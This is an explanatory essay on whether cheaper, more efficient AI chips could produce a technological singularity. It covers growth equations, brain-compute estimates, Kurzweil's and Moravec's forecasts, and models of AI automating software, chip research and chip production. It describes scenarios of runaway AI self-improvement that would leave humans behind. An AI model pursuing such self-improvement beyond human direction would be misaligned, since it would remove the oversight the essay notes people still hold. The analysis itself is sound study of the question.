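# Could cheaper and more efficient AI hardware lead to a technological singularity?

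## What the question asks, and the quantities it turns on

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technical progress far faster than ever before. Writers tied it to computer hardware early on. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computers, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

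Computers have kept improving since, and AI companies now buy very large numbers of chips built for AI. Each generation does more calculation per dollar and per unit of electricity than the last. People disagree about whether this process, carried far enough, could bring about a singularity, but they often have different events in mind and different ideas of who or what would be improving the chips.

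### Three meanings of "singularity"

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). Three of them matter for hardware: unbounded growth, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon.

In its strict sense, which comes from mathematics, "singularity" means unbounded growth. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), uses the word for infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. In a standard equation for such growth, the capability of AI systems, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kAᵖ, where k sets the pace and p sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. If p is 1, growth is exponential, and A becomes very large but is finite on every date. If p is greater than 1, A grows without limit as a definite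 date approaches. For example, with p = 2, a starting value of 1 and k = 0.1 per year, A reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after about nine years and eleven months, and it has no finite value at year ten. Exponential growth with the same starting value and k would have reached only about 2.7 by then.

Hardly anyone expects growth to reach a literal infinity. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find it plausible, and Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is not sure that anyone in the field believes in it. Ord and Sandberg still defend the equations, arguing that such a curve may fit a long period of real growth before some limit takes over. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, as in the equation dA/dt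 = A log A. Growth that is "faster than exponential" is therefore not necessarily "singular".

An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability that happens because AI systems do the work of improving AI. In Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), more than twenty researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies describe it roughly as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design machines that were better than itself. He argued that an "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence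 far behind.

Good thought the conclusion was unquestionable, but many people have since disputed it. As Ord observes, the argument tacitly assumes that the step repeats, with each machine designing a better successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, identifies this assumption as the main difficulty in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If each round of improvement yields enough to make the next round larger, the process accelerates; if it yields less, the process dies out. Good's reasoning does not establish which would happen. It also leaves open whether the better design would be a better chip or a better program, which is the subject of much of the dispute about hardware.

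Vinge himself used "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned that nobody can foresee what a mind much cleverer than their own will do. This is a claim about the limits of forecasters, so no figure for the price or speed of chips could confirm it. It is also hard to reconcile with forecasts drawn from hardware trends. Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay for his institute, MIRI, that anyone who predicts the world of 2099 by extending today's rate of chip improvement past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI has assumed both that such a world is predictable and that cleverer engineers would not speed up the trend.

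The claim that cheaper hardware could lead to a singularity is best read as a claim about an intelligence explosion, because that is the sense of the word that evidence about chips can bear on. Popular usage is looser. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes one industry figure as saying "We are in the Singularity", and also reports that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

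### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers in enormous quantities. An AI chip is a processor built to do many of these operations at once. The leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A single multiplication or addition is a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"). FLOP measures an amount of calculation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. "Compute" is the general word for the calculation available or used.

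Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, chips run a model on a vast set of examples or practice tasks, score the output, adjust the model's numbers slightly so that it would have scored better, and repeat. A training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In inference, chips run the finished model, without changing its numbers, to answer a question or carry out a task. The developer pays for a training run once per model and for inference every time anybody uses the model.

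Cheaper chips can advance AI in two ways. More training compute may produce a more capable model. More inference compute lets a developer run more copies of its existing model, or run them faster, and if the copies can do research, this amounts to hiring more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats inference compute as the relevant kind for automating research. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. This estimate depends on expert-level skill, which extra inference compute may not supply.

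### Price-performance, energy efficiency and effective compute

Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that one dollar of chips buys, adjusted for inflation. It can improve even as chips become more expensive. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, compares Nvidia's P100 from 2016, at $5,700, with its H100 from 2022, at $34,000. The H100 costs six times as much but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which implies that it is about a hundred times as fast. Part of that gain comes from using numbers with fewer digits, since halving the number of digits roughly doubles the speed. A FLOP in 2026 is therefore often less precise than one in 2016, though AI models have turned out to work well with the lower precision.

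The first of two simple identities follows from the definition:

compute bought = spending × price-performance

Suppose a chip costs $25,000 and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations a second). Its price-performance is 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. A company that spends $1 billion on such chips gets 40,000 of them, with a combined speed of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If they ran at full speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

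Because total compute is spending multiplied by compute per dollar, a tenfold rise could come from chips that do ten times as much work per dollar, a budget ten times as large, or some mixture of the two. A graph of rising compute therefore does not by itself show that hardware progress caused the rise. Hutter draws a related distinction between an "inward" explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever better computers, and an "outward" one, in which ever more matter is turned into computers of fixed quality. He notes that computing has actually grown in both ways at once.

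Energy efficiency is the calculation that a chip does per unit of electrical energy, measured in FLOP per joule. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP per joule is the same thing as FLOP/s per watt. That gives the second identity:

power drawn = compute rate ÷ energy efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. If the illustrative chip draws 1,000 watts, its energy efficiency is 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the company's 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s requires 4 × 10⁷ watts, or 40 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

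The two identities are more informative together. The table below starts from the example company and doubles its compute in two different ways.

| Illustrative case | Spending | Price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) | Energy efficiency (FLOP per joule) | Compute rate (FLOP/s) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 40 MW |
| Same chips, twice the money | $2 billion | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 80 MW |
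| Same money, chips twice as good on both counts | $1 billion | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 40 MW |

Better chips double the compute without raising the power bill, whereas more spending doubles both. The last row is close to what has happened to chips. Epoch AI finds that price-performance and energy efficiency have improved at roughly the same rate, so the watts drawn per dollar of chips have stayed about flat. The industry's demand for electricity has therefore grown roughly in step with its spending on hardware. More efficient chips have not reduced total demand, because buyers have added chips faster than engineers have made them more efficient.

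Neither identity includes software. A better algorithm can get the same result from fewer operations. To count that gain alongside hardware, researchers use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer with ten times the chips and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. Davidson and colleagues (2026) use the same form in their model of AI research. The supply of AI labour is L = C × A, where C is the compute devoted to research and A is the efficiency with which AI systems turn compute into work. Ord's criticism of the model is that a rise in L means more labour, and more labour of the same quality is not the same as greater intelligence. He calls an explosion in L alone a "labour explosion". His criticism also applies to effective compute whenever it is used as a measure of progress in general.

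### The open claim and the closed claim

"Cheaper hardware could lead to a singularity" covers two claims, which need different evidence.

The open claim is that a singularity will follow if people keep making compute cheaper, much as they have for decades, and companies keep buying more of it. AI results from this hardware trend and need not contribute to it. AI systems may do AI research once they are good enough, but the claim requires that human engineers can keep improving chips until then. It also requires that AI capability increase with compute. Hutter distinguishes a "speed explosion", a rapid increase in computational resources, from an intelligence explosion, and cheaper chips alone produce only a speed explosion. Yudkowsky describes how the second requirement could fail even if the engineering goes well. If ever-faster chips accomplished little more than their predecessors, too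 few customers would buy them to justify paying for new factories, and the trend would stop.

The closed claim requires AI to take over hardware progress, so that better chips produce better AI, which in turn produces better chips. Yudkowsky contrasts the two outlooks through an exchange with the futurist Ray Kurzweil about Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil, answering on the spot, treated the trend as the basic fact and expected machine superintelligence to supply whatever was needed to keep it on course. Yudkowsky objected that the pace of the trend depends on the engineers, so it should speed up if they do.

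Hutter illustrates this by supposing that human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that AI researchers running on those computers then replace the engineers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. The infinite series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, at which point computing speed would be infinite. Hutter traces this argument to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and considers it the most compelling one for a singularity.

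Unbounded growth enters the discussion of hardware only here, not in the open claim. Yudkowsky keeps only the qualitative point that researchers who could use their work to speed themselves up ought to progress substantially faster; he does not offer the 36 months as a real estimate. The sum also depends on every step getting shorter, including manufacturing. Ord shows that if each trip round the loop takes some fixed minimum time, growth does not become infinite at any finite date, however large the gain per trip.

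The claims are hard to separate cleanly in practice, because engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. But the closed claim requires AI to replace all or most of the engineers' own labour, along the whole chain from design to factory. Hardware progress may also depend on automation. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if nobody managed to automate the growing complexity of design work, hardware improvement would level off and the singularity might never come. In that case, the open claim would fail too.

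### Where the disagreement lies

There are four positions on these claims. Some people think cheaper computing is enough by itself, because the long fall in its cost will take AI past human ability while human engineers remain in charge of the chips. Others expect AI to speed up hardware progress, so that each generation of chips helps bring the next one sooner. Those who put software first, including Chan and colleagues, point out that developers can use a better AI system for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Sceptics argue that chips are running out of room to improve, whether humans or AI do the engineering.

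The disagreement is largely about facts: how much of the growth in compute has come from cheaper chips and how much from bigger budgets, whether more compute has made AI more capable, whether electricity and cooling will slow the growth in compute, and whether AI can speed up chip design and manufacturing.

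## The case that cheaper computing is enough by itself

In the oldest hardware argument, the human brain is a computer of a certain size. If someone can estimate how much calculation a brain does, and the price of calculation keeps falling exponentially, they can predict when a brain's worth of computing will cost less than a person's wages. Programs that make good use of it will follow, the argument goes, and the machines will keep getting cheaper and faster after they match people. Human engineers could do all of this without help from machine minds. The argument moves from the open claim to the closed one only at the last step, when machine minds take over research on computers and growth runs away.

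### Moravec's estimate

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching a retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

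Moravec checked his estimate of the whole brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. This check is weak because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency.

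Supercomputers in 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the computing power Moravec thought was needed to imitate one person, but he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine for that. He set the price threshold at $1,000 and, by extending the price trend, expected a powerful enough machine to reach it in the 2020s.

Moravec argued that better software would follow from better hardware, because AI programs had always improved about as fast as researchers got better computers. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but AI laboratories bought cheaper machines and shared them among more people, so a typical program still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 that figure doubled every year, to 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. On this view, AI had disappointed people for thirty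 years because its programs had too little computing power.

Moravec's own forecasts changed considerably. In an early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought a million-fold gap between computers and brains could be closed in ten years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how his estimate of the brain's computing power then rose from 10¹² to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, while the forecast date slipped to about 2030. The higher estimate explains only part of the delay. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a hundredfold increase in the estimate adds about thirteen years. The early dates also assumed a national effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, whereas the later ones assumed a personal computer.

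### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, centred his argument on the price trend. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time, which was three years until 1950, had shrunk to one year by 2001. He attributed this to feedback between computing power per dollar, V, and the stock of knowledge about building computers, W. If V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, both grow exponentially. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially and W grows at a rate proportional to N × V, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. This growth is still finite on every date, as he acknowledged, so his "Singularity" is a period of extremely fast change and not a mathematical infinity.

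Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second (10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations a second per connection). He expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by about 2023. His best-known dates, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), are 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the Singularity.

Moravec's price forecast has proved more accurate than Kurzweil's. Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁴ instructions a second in the 2020s. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post defending Kurzweil's curve, lists a $270 graphics card that delivers about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, and puts Nvidia's H100 at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000 in its least precise arithmetic. Instructions and FLOP are not quite the same, but both figures are close to a forecast made a quarter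 of a century earlier. Kurzweil's figure for 2023 was about a hundred times too high. If price-performance doubles every two to three years, hardware will take another 13 to 20 years to reach it.

The post nonetheless defends the faster-than-exponential fit. It argues that recent studies find doubling times of two to three years because they look at a single technology, and progress in every technology levels off before the next one replaces it. Over the whole period since 1900, it argues, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the fit implies that it had reached 0.93 years by 2023. The post predicts about a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

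The arithmetic is shaky even if its assumptions are accepted, because a doubling time of 0.93 years, shortening slowly, gives about eight doublings in seven years, or roughly a 250-fold gain. The author also concedes in the comments that the curve was fitted by eye to Kurzweil's. Hutter, crediting the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, had already warned about how data are selected for such plots. Other commenters raised physical limits. A former chip designer gave the most telling reply, that the last three 100-fold gains in performance per dollar had taken about six, nine and eleven years. Those figures imply doubling times of roughly 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years, so the trend has been slowing, while the fit requires it to accelerate.

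The open claim can still be true, since an ordinary exponential also reaches any given threshold, only later. But an ordinary exponential doesn't suggest that the price curve was already heading for something like a singularity before any machine began doing research.

### The speed-up sum

The step from cheap minds to runaway growth has its earliest mathematical form in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with 1 as the size of the human community at the start. Let x be computing power per dollar and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

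dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Spending adds researchers, and each dollar adds more as computing gets cheaper. Researchers in turn make computing cheaper, at a percentage rate proportional to their number. Solomonoff chose A so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Setting R to 1 means spending enough each year to buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price. Under these equations, c becomes infinite after about 4½ years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and about 21½ years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait only about five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

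Solomonoff took the infinity in his equations as a sign that they break down, and predicted a community at least a hundred times larger. He estimated that ten thousand brain-equivalent machines would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. By then, $10 million a year would be enough to start the 11-year period.

In a 1996 essay Yudkowsky reduced the idea to a few lines, which Hutter quotes. As in Hutter's 36-month example, machine researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, but here the first doubling takes two years:

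2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling would complete a thousandfold gain about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. Yudkowsky now regards everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

The main assumption behind this sum is that each doubling takes the same amount of thought. Suppose instead that each doubling needs f times as much thought as the last. The doublings then take 2, 2(f/2), 2(f/2)² years and so on, which adds up to 4/(2 − f) years if f is below 2. With f at 1.5, the total is eight years. With f at exactly 2, every doubling takes two years, so the researchers keep getting faster but computing improves only at the ordinary Moore's Law rate. With f above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Solomonoff also assumes that progress doesn't get harder, because his constant A has each researcher adding the same percentage improvement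 however good computers have become. Kurzweil assumes the same in his rule that knowledge grows in proportion to computation.

### Did human-level AI arrive with the hardware?

If hardware were all that mattered, capable machines should have appeared at about the time a brain's worth of computing became affordable. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, converted Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At the going rate of about 10⁻¹³ dollars to run one FLOP/s of capacity for an hour, that much computing cost about $3 an hour. She estimated that the hardware had begun to cost less than a $100-an-hour worker around 2009.

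There was no human-level AI in 2015, so either the brain does more computation than Moravec thought, or hardware matters less than the argument requires, or both. Grace could not tell which, because other estimates of the brain's computation ran as high as 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which would have cost $1 trillion an hour. She noted that if people were sure they had passed the threshold uneventfully, they could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important.

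One defence is that Moravec's number was too low. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than thirty experts and found that Moravec's retina calculation was flawed because retinas do much more than detect edges and motion. For example, they can anticipate movement and signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, though Carlsmith had little confidence in those figures.

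Carlsmith put more weight on counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and on his preferred estimates each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

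The table shows these estimates alongside prices. The hourly costs for Carlsmith's figures and all of the last column are illustrative. The last column assumes an H100 that costs $30,603 and runs at its top advertised speed for 16-bit numbers, and it leaves out electricity and other equipment.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour, 2015 | Price of enough chips, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
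| Moravec, as Grace converts it | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | $500 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | $100 | $15,000 |
| Kurzweil's later figure, as Grace gives it | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $150,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of the range | 10¹⁷ | $10,000 | $1.5 million |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | $100 million | $15 billion |

A higher estimate of the brain's computing power explains fairly well why AI had not caused a revolution by 2015. Hardware capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s then cost about as much as an expensive professional, so nobody should have expected one yet. The explanation works less well for the years since. At 2023 prices, the chips for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about 60 cents an hour when spread over three years of continuous use, and the chips for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, cost about $60 an hour. AI systems have improved enormously since 2015, but in 2026, as Axios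 reported, people still chose the research goals and checked the results. Anyone who attributes the whole delay to the brain's computing power now needs an estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is possible but no longer a natural reading of the evidence.

### The hardware overhang

The better defence is that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. Kurzweil wrote this in 2001, and expected the software to come from scanning and copying the brain. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, which he expected in 1 to 50 years. Moravec compared computing power to rising water that would take about half a century from 1998 to cover the last human skills.

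Carlsmith's distinction between running a system and training it makes this defence more precise. The brain estimates cover only running, and training means running a system a very large number of times. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day nearly 1,400 years. Computing that was cheap enough to run a mind in 2015 may therefore have been far too expensive to train one. This helps the hardware argument because the requirement is still computing, only more of it, and training uses that computing to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand.

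If software does arrive late, its effects could be more abrupt. The computing needed to run human-level AI would already be plentiful when somebody worked out how to build it, a situation later writers call a hardware overhang. Suppose the program comes ten years after the hardware became affordable, and price-performance has doubled every two years since. The money that would have bought the hardware to run one machine researcher then buys enough for 32. Training adds to the effect. Moravec imagined factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots they trained, and such a computer could run about a thousand copies of the finished program as soon as training ended. Kurzweil similarly argued that a machine that matched human intelligence would "necessarily soar past it", because billions of other computers can at once copy whatever one learns.

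The reply is coherent, but it greatly weakens the case. If software determines the arrival date, forecasters can no longer use chip prices to predict when human-level AI will arrive, only how much of it there will be at that point. The reply is also hard to refute, since a defender can blame any delay on missing software.

### Whether faster computing amounts to greater intelligence

In a 2018 post for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten objected that exponential growth does not imply an explosion. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, but nobody gets suddenly rich from it. He argued that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human life, because turning computation into things people value brings sharply diminishing returns.

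Felten used chess as his example. Computing power grew exponentially for more than thirty years, while the ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line. He argued that if designing better machines is like chess, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

Moravec had used chess ratings as evidence for the opposite view, and both readings fit the same history. A straight line that rises past the world champion still produces a superhuman chess player, which is enough to support the open claim. Whether the line is straight also depends on the scale. A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Felten does establish that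 a smooth exponential contains no special moment at which an explosion begins. Such a moment has to come from machines improving machines, and his doubt about the returns to that work is the same as the doubt about f in the speed-up sum.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) argues that diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling, since the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. But the series takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, and growth that slow would never look like an explosion.

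A more basic doubt is whether speed is intelligence at all. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that a dog that thinks faster is still a dog. Yampolskiy replied that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, and that Walsh's argument would remain speculation until someone could test it on an accurately simulated dog.

Hutter argues that if a mind and its surroundings speed up together, the mind notices no difference. If only the mind speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but from its point of view the world slows down and new information arrives less often. He suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information, however long they think. The machine researchers in the speed-up calculation would be in this position. By the tenth doubling they would think about a thousand times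 as fast as at first, so they would wait the equivalent of nearly three years for an experiment that takes one day in the outside world.

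## The case that AI will speed up hardware progress itself

Machine researchers who think a thousand times as fast as people would still have to wait for factories to make the chips they designed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) allow for such delays in a newer version of the closed claim, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for Forethought, a group that studies large strategic questions about AI. They divide the work of improving AI into software, chip technology and chip production. For each, they ask what AI would have to take over, how long the results would take to produce better AI, and whether each round of improvement would come faster than the last.

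### The three loops

In the software loop, AI does the work of an AI company's technical staff. It improves training algorithms, data and the techniques for getting more out of a finished model, which produces better AI that can improve them further. The main delay is training each new model, which takes months, although developers can upgrade an existing model much faster. This loop can run on chips that companies already own.

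In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by replacing the researchers at companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The new chips make better AI possible, and that AI improves chips further. But factories need months to adopt new technology and many more months to make enough chips to matter. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months, and one estimate based on that growth is that factories would need roughly a year to make as many new chips as already exist.

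That timetable suits chip design better than manufacturing technology. One reader pointed out online that improvements to ASML's machines often require new factories, and the authors agreed. They note in their appendix that existing factories can often start making a new chip design immediately, but an improved printing machine has to be built and installed first. They still don't expect the slowest steps to determine the overall speed, because the fast steps would produce better AI, which could find ways to shorten the slow ones. Their reply works if better designs alone can deliver large gains. If most of the remaining gains need new machines and factories, the delay in this loop is closer to years.

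The chip production loop raises the number of chips. Robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the factories. More factories make more chips. These chips run more and better AI, which designs better robots. Each new factory takes years to build.

The authors expect AI to automate software work first because it is entirely virtual, AI companies can observe their own staff and generate their own training data, and the quick results give them an incentive to start there. Chip research should follow later because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't build AI. The tasks are also more varied, and researchers have to test their ideas in the physical world, which makes it harder to give an AI system automatic feedback. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

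People could do much of the physical work at first. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a stage in which AI directs human workers and makes them at least about as productive as the best workers today. This stage would probably come before fully autonomous factories, since AI needs only cognitive skills to give good instructions. But it would enlarge the physical economy by only a moderate factor, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Robots would have to take over the physical work for the production loop to continue.

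Each loop would keep running after the next one starts, so Davidson and colleagues describe three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three. The last two are versions of the closed claim. They could happen even if the software loop stalled, and new chips might then restart it by allowing further software improvements designed to exploit them.

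### The condition for acceleration

Feedback makes progress accelerate only if each doubling of computing takes less than twice as much thought as the last. The speed-up sum in the previous section depends on this condition. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, express it as r > 1, where r, the returns to research, is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

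Let A be the quality of chips, measured by price-performance, and let R be the amount of research done each year. Suppose that

growth rate of A = k × R × A^(−1/r)

where k is a constant. The last factor represents rising difficulty: as chips get better, the same amount of research produces a smaller percentage improvement. If r is large, the difficulty rises slowly. Adding up the research over time makes A proportional to total research raised to the power r, which matches the definition. With r at 3, for example, doubling all the research ever done doubles chip quality three times, an eightfold gain.

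While people do the research, R depends on how many engineers companies hire. Once AI does all of it, better chips mean more research, because the same money runs more machine researchers. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* uses the equivalent assumption for software, with research labour proportional to the level of the software. If R is proportional to A, then

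growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r)

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and progress speeds up as chips improve. When r is 1, growth stays exponential, and when r is below 1, growth slows down. Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

The table works through some illustrative cases in which the first doubling takes two years and nothing else causes delays.

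| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 29 years | 107 years |
| 1 | The same | 2 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 32 days | 6.6 years |
| No diminishing returns | Half as long | 1.4 days | Just under 4 years |

The bottom row is Yudkowsky's four-year sum, which in effect assumes that r is infinite. With r at 2, the infinite series adds up to about 6.8 years. In the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ from the first section, p equals 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Ord's point about a minimum time for each cycle of the loop applies here too.

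Davidson and colleagues use human population to illustrate growth with r above 1. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. The population doubling that began around the year 0 took 1,100 years, and the one that ended in 2000 took 40. They stress that this kind of growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve, because r eventually falls below 1 near some limit. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, mainly because families have become smaller, not because food has run out.

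In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the commenter OscarD doubted that acceleration is the most important question. AI could make progress much faster when it first replaces human researchers, even if progress slowed afterwards. OscarD thought it more useful to ask when the change begins, how sudden it is, how far progress goes and how soon it levels off.

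A hypothetical example supports the objection. Suppose automation makes chip research ten times as fast overnight, so that a doubling takes 0.2 years instead of two, but r is only 0.7. The first eight doublings would still take less than six years, compared with sixteen at the old pace, and chips would be 256 times as good. The ninth doubling would be the first to take longer than two years. The authors concede in a footnote that an intelligence explosion could consist of a large initial speed-up and no acceleration. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out runaway growth, but progress could still be very fast over a decade.

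### Where the estimates come from

The table below gives the authors' estimates for each loop by itself. They describe the odds and the figures for room as very rough.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Odds of acceleration | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | All computing hardware research | Many months | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
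| Chip production | All labour to build and run chip factories | Years | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

The estimate for chip technology starts from historical data, which suggest that FLOP per dollar has recently doubled about five times for each doubling of all inputs to hardware research. But AI would replace only the thinking, not the laboratories and equipment. The estimate assumes that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, which lowers r from about 5 to 3. It then rises to 6, because better chips allow developers to train more capable models as well as run more copies. It falls to perhaps 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and a little further because some experts think present chip technology is near its limits.

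Only the starting figure comes from measurement, but the conclusion would hold even if most of the later steps changed. Without the doubling for more capable models, r would still be about 2. If r started at 5, it would fall below 1 only if thinking made up less than a fifth of the inputs. The weak point is the starting figure, because it describes chips that were further from physical limits than future chips will be. The authors seem to share this doubt, since they give the loop only a 65% chance even though their estimate of r is well above the threshold.

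The software estimate involves more judgement. Epoch AI's study of image recognition found an r of about 1.4 for the efficiency of training, and its estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for problem solvers. In an online comment, Davidson explained how he got from 1.4 to his central estimate of 1.2. He doubled the figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. He lowered it to 3 because researchers would no longer get more compute for experiments each year, and to 1.7 because they would lose the easy discoveries that come with larger hardware. Finally, he lowered it to 1.2 to account for discoveries getting harder, and gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

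The final estimate is close to the initial one only because large adjustments in opposite directions almost cancel out. Davidson made the cuts from 4 to 1.7 because he assumed a fixed stock of chips. If AI were also improving chips, those cuts should be smaller, so the hardware loops could strengthen the software loop as well as add their own progress to it.

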